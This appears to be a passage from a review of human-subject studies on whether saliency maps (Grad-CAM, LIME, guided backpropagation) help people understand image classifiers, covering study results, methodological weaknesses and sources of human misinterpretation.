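| Task | Effect of saliency maps in the review |
|---|---|
| Detect a fault or bias in the model | The most consistent benefits |
| Learn how a model distinguishes two similar kinds of leaf | Helpful |
| Understand why a model confuses two similar kinds of fox | Not helpful |
| Classify everyday objects in the images oneself | No convincing benefit |

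Müller's explanation for this pattern is that a map shows where the model found evidence, but not what it found there. People can use it to notice a cactus beside a bird, but not to understand why a model takes a downy woodpecker for a hairy one, because the map highlights the bird in both cases. The leaf and fox results come from experiments by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues. Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments always had to predict the model's answer, so a difference in the question cannot explain why maps helped with the leaves and not with the foxes.

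The evidence on detecting faults is weaker than the table suggests. The experiment with wolves and huskies had no separate control group, and in the dog-breed study with planted shortcuts, the researchers concluded that the maps were ineffective. In most such experiments, the researchers also chose biases that a map could show.

The type of saliency map seems to matter less than the task. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a study with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three explained images of a class, estimated the model's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further images the model would classify correctly.

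| Map | Average error in the estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, but better than guided backpropagation only at estimating accuracy. No group worked without maps, so it's unclear whether any of the maps helped. If the model classified 75% of the further images correctly, a person could ignore the maps, always answer "correct", and be wrong only 25% of the time. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the earlier tests with random weights, yet people did nearly as well with them as with Grad-CAM. This suggests that people learned more from the photographs than from the maps.

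Participants rated the three types of map equally for trust and satisfaction, although some types were more useful than others. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people understood. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings cannot measure whether the students understood the model correctly.

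Two other studies from 2026 used tasks with a right answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants had to say which of two objects in an image a heatmap explained, if either. This task tests how well people read a single heatmap, not what they conclude about a class.

The task in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) more closely resembles inferring a general rule from a few images. Twenty-one people studied two units of a model, one that responded to bare branches and one that responded to water. For each unit, they saw five bird photographs that strongly activated it, with marks showing where it responded, and named what it responded to. They then predicted its response in each part of ten more images, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. The random images can expose a name that is too broad, such as "plants" for branches. However,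 the researchers excluded people whose names for both units were missing or very vague, which probably makes people look more accurate than they are.

### Three causes of error and what reduces them

People can draw a wrong conclusion because the map is misleading, because the images are unrepresentative, or because they expect the model to reason like a person. Some of the studies remove or change one of these causes and leave the others in place, so the causes can be roughly separated.

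The TCAV experiment is the clearest evidence that maps can mislead people, because their conclusions changed with the type of map. Choosing a better map reduced errors slightly in Kares and colleagues' study. Structured attention graphs, which show several regions of an image that are each sufficient for the classifier's prediction, helped more, but only on questions about the same image.

Müller recommends adding information about concepts to maps, because this helped more than maps alone in all six studies she cites for the comparison. At least two of the six only weakly support combining maps with concepts. In the TCAV experiment, people never saw a concept score, and in the dog-breed study, participants saw either maps or TCAV scores, but not both.

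Johnson and colleagues provide the best evidence on unrepresentative images. The students saw no maps that could have misled them, and each saw groups of images from all three sources, so a difference in ability cannot explain why 73% of hypotheses were correct with DOMINO and 35% with random errors. Of the remedies measured in these studies, using DOMINO to select images also most clearly reduced wrong hypotheses about a class of images. But more than a quarter of the hypotheses from DOMINO's groups were still wrong, and the program selects images partly because the model fails on them. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing users images that contradict their hypothesis, but they did not test this.

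Errors by the reader are harder to isolate. Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study may have expected the model to recognise any animal they could easily recognise themselves, or they may simply have been optimistic. Müller found related errors in other studies. People tend to conclude that a model is right when its map highlights a sensible area, and to agree with its wrong answers more often when they have a map. The practitioners in the bird study similarly assumed that features behind correct predictions must be relevant.

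Saliency maps can sometimes correct this kind of error. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, which Müller describes, the maps were particularly helpful when the model misclassified a familiar image. They may have reminded people that an image they find easy can be difficult for the model. Judging by the dog-breed study, a general warning about shortcuts is less helpful to people with saliency maps.
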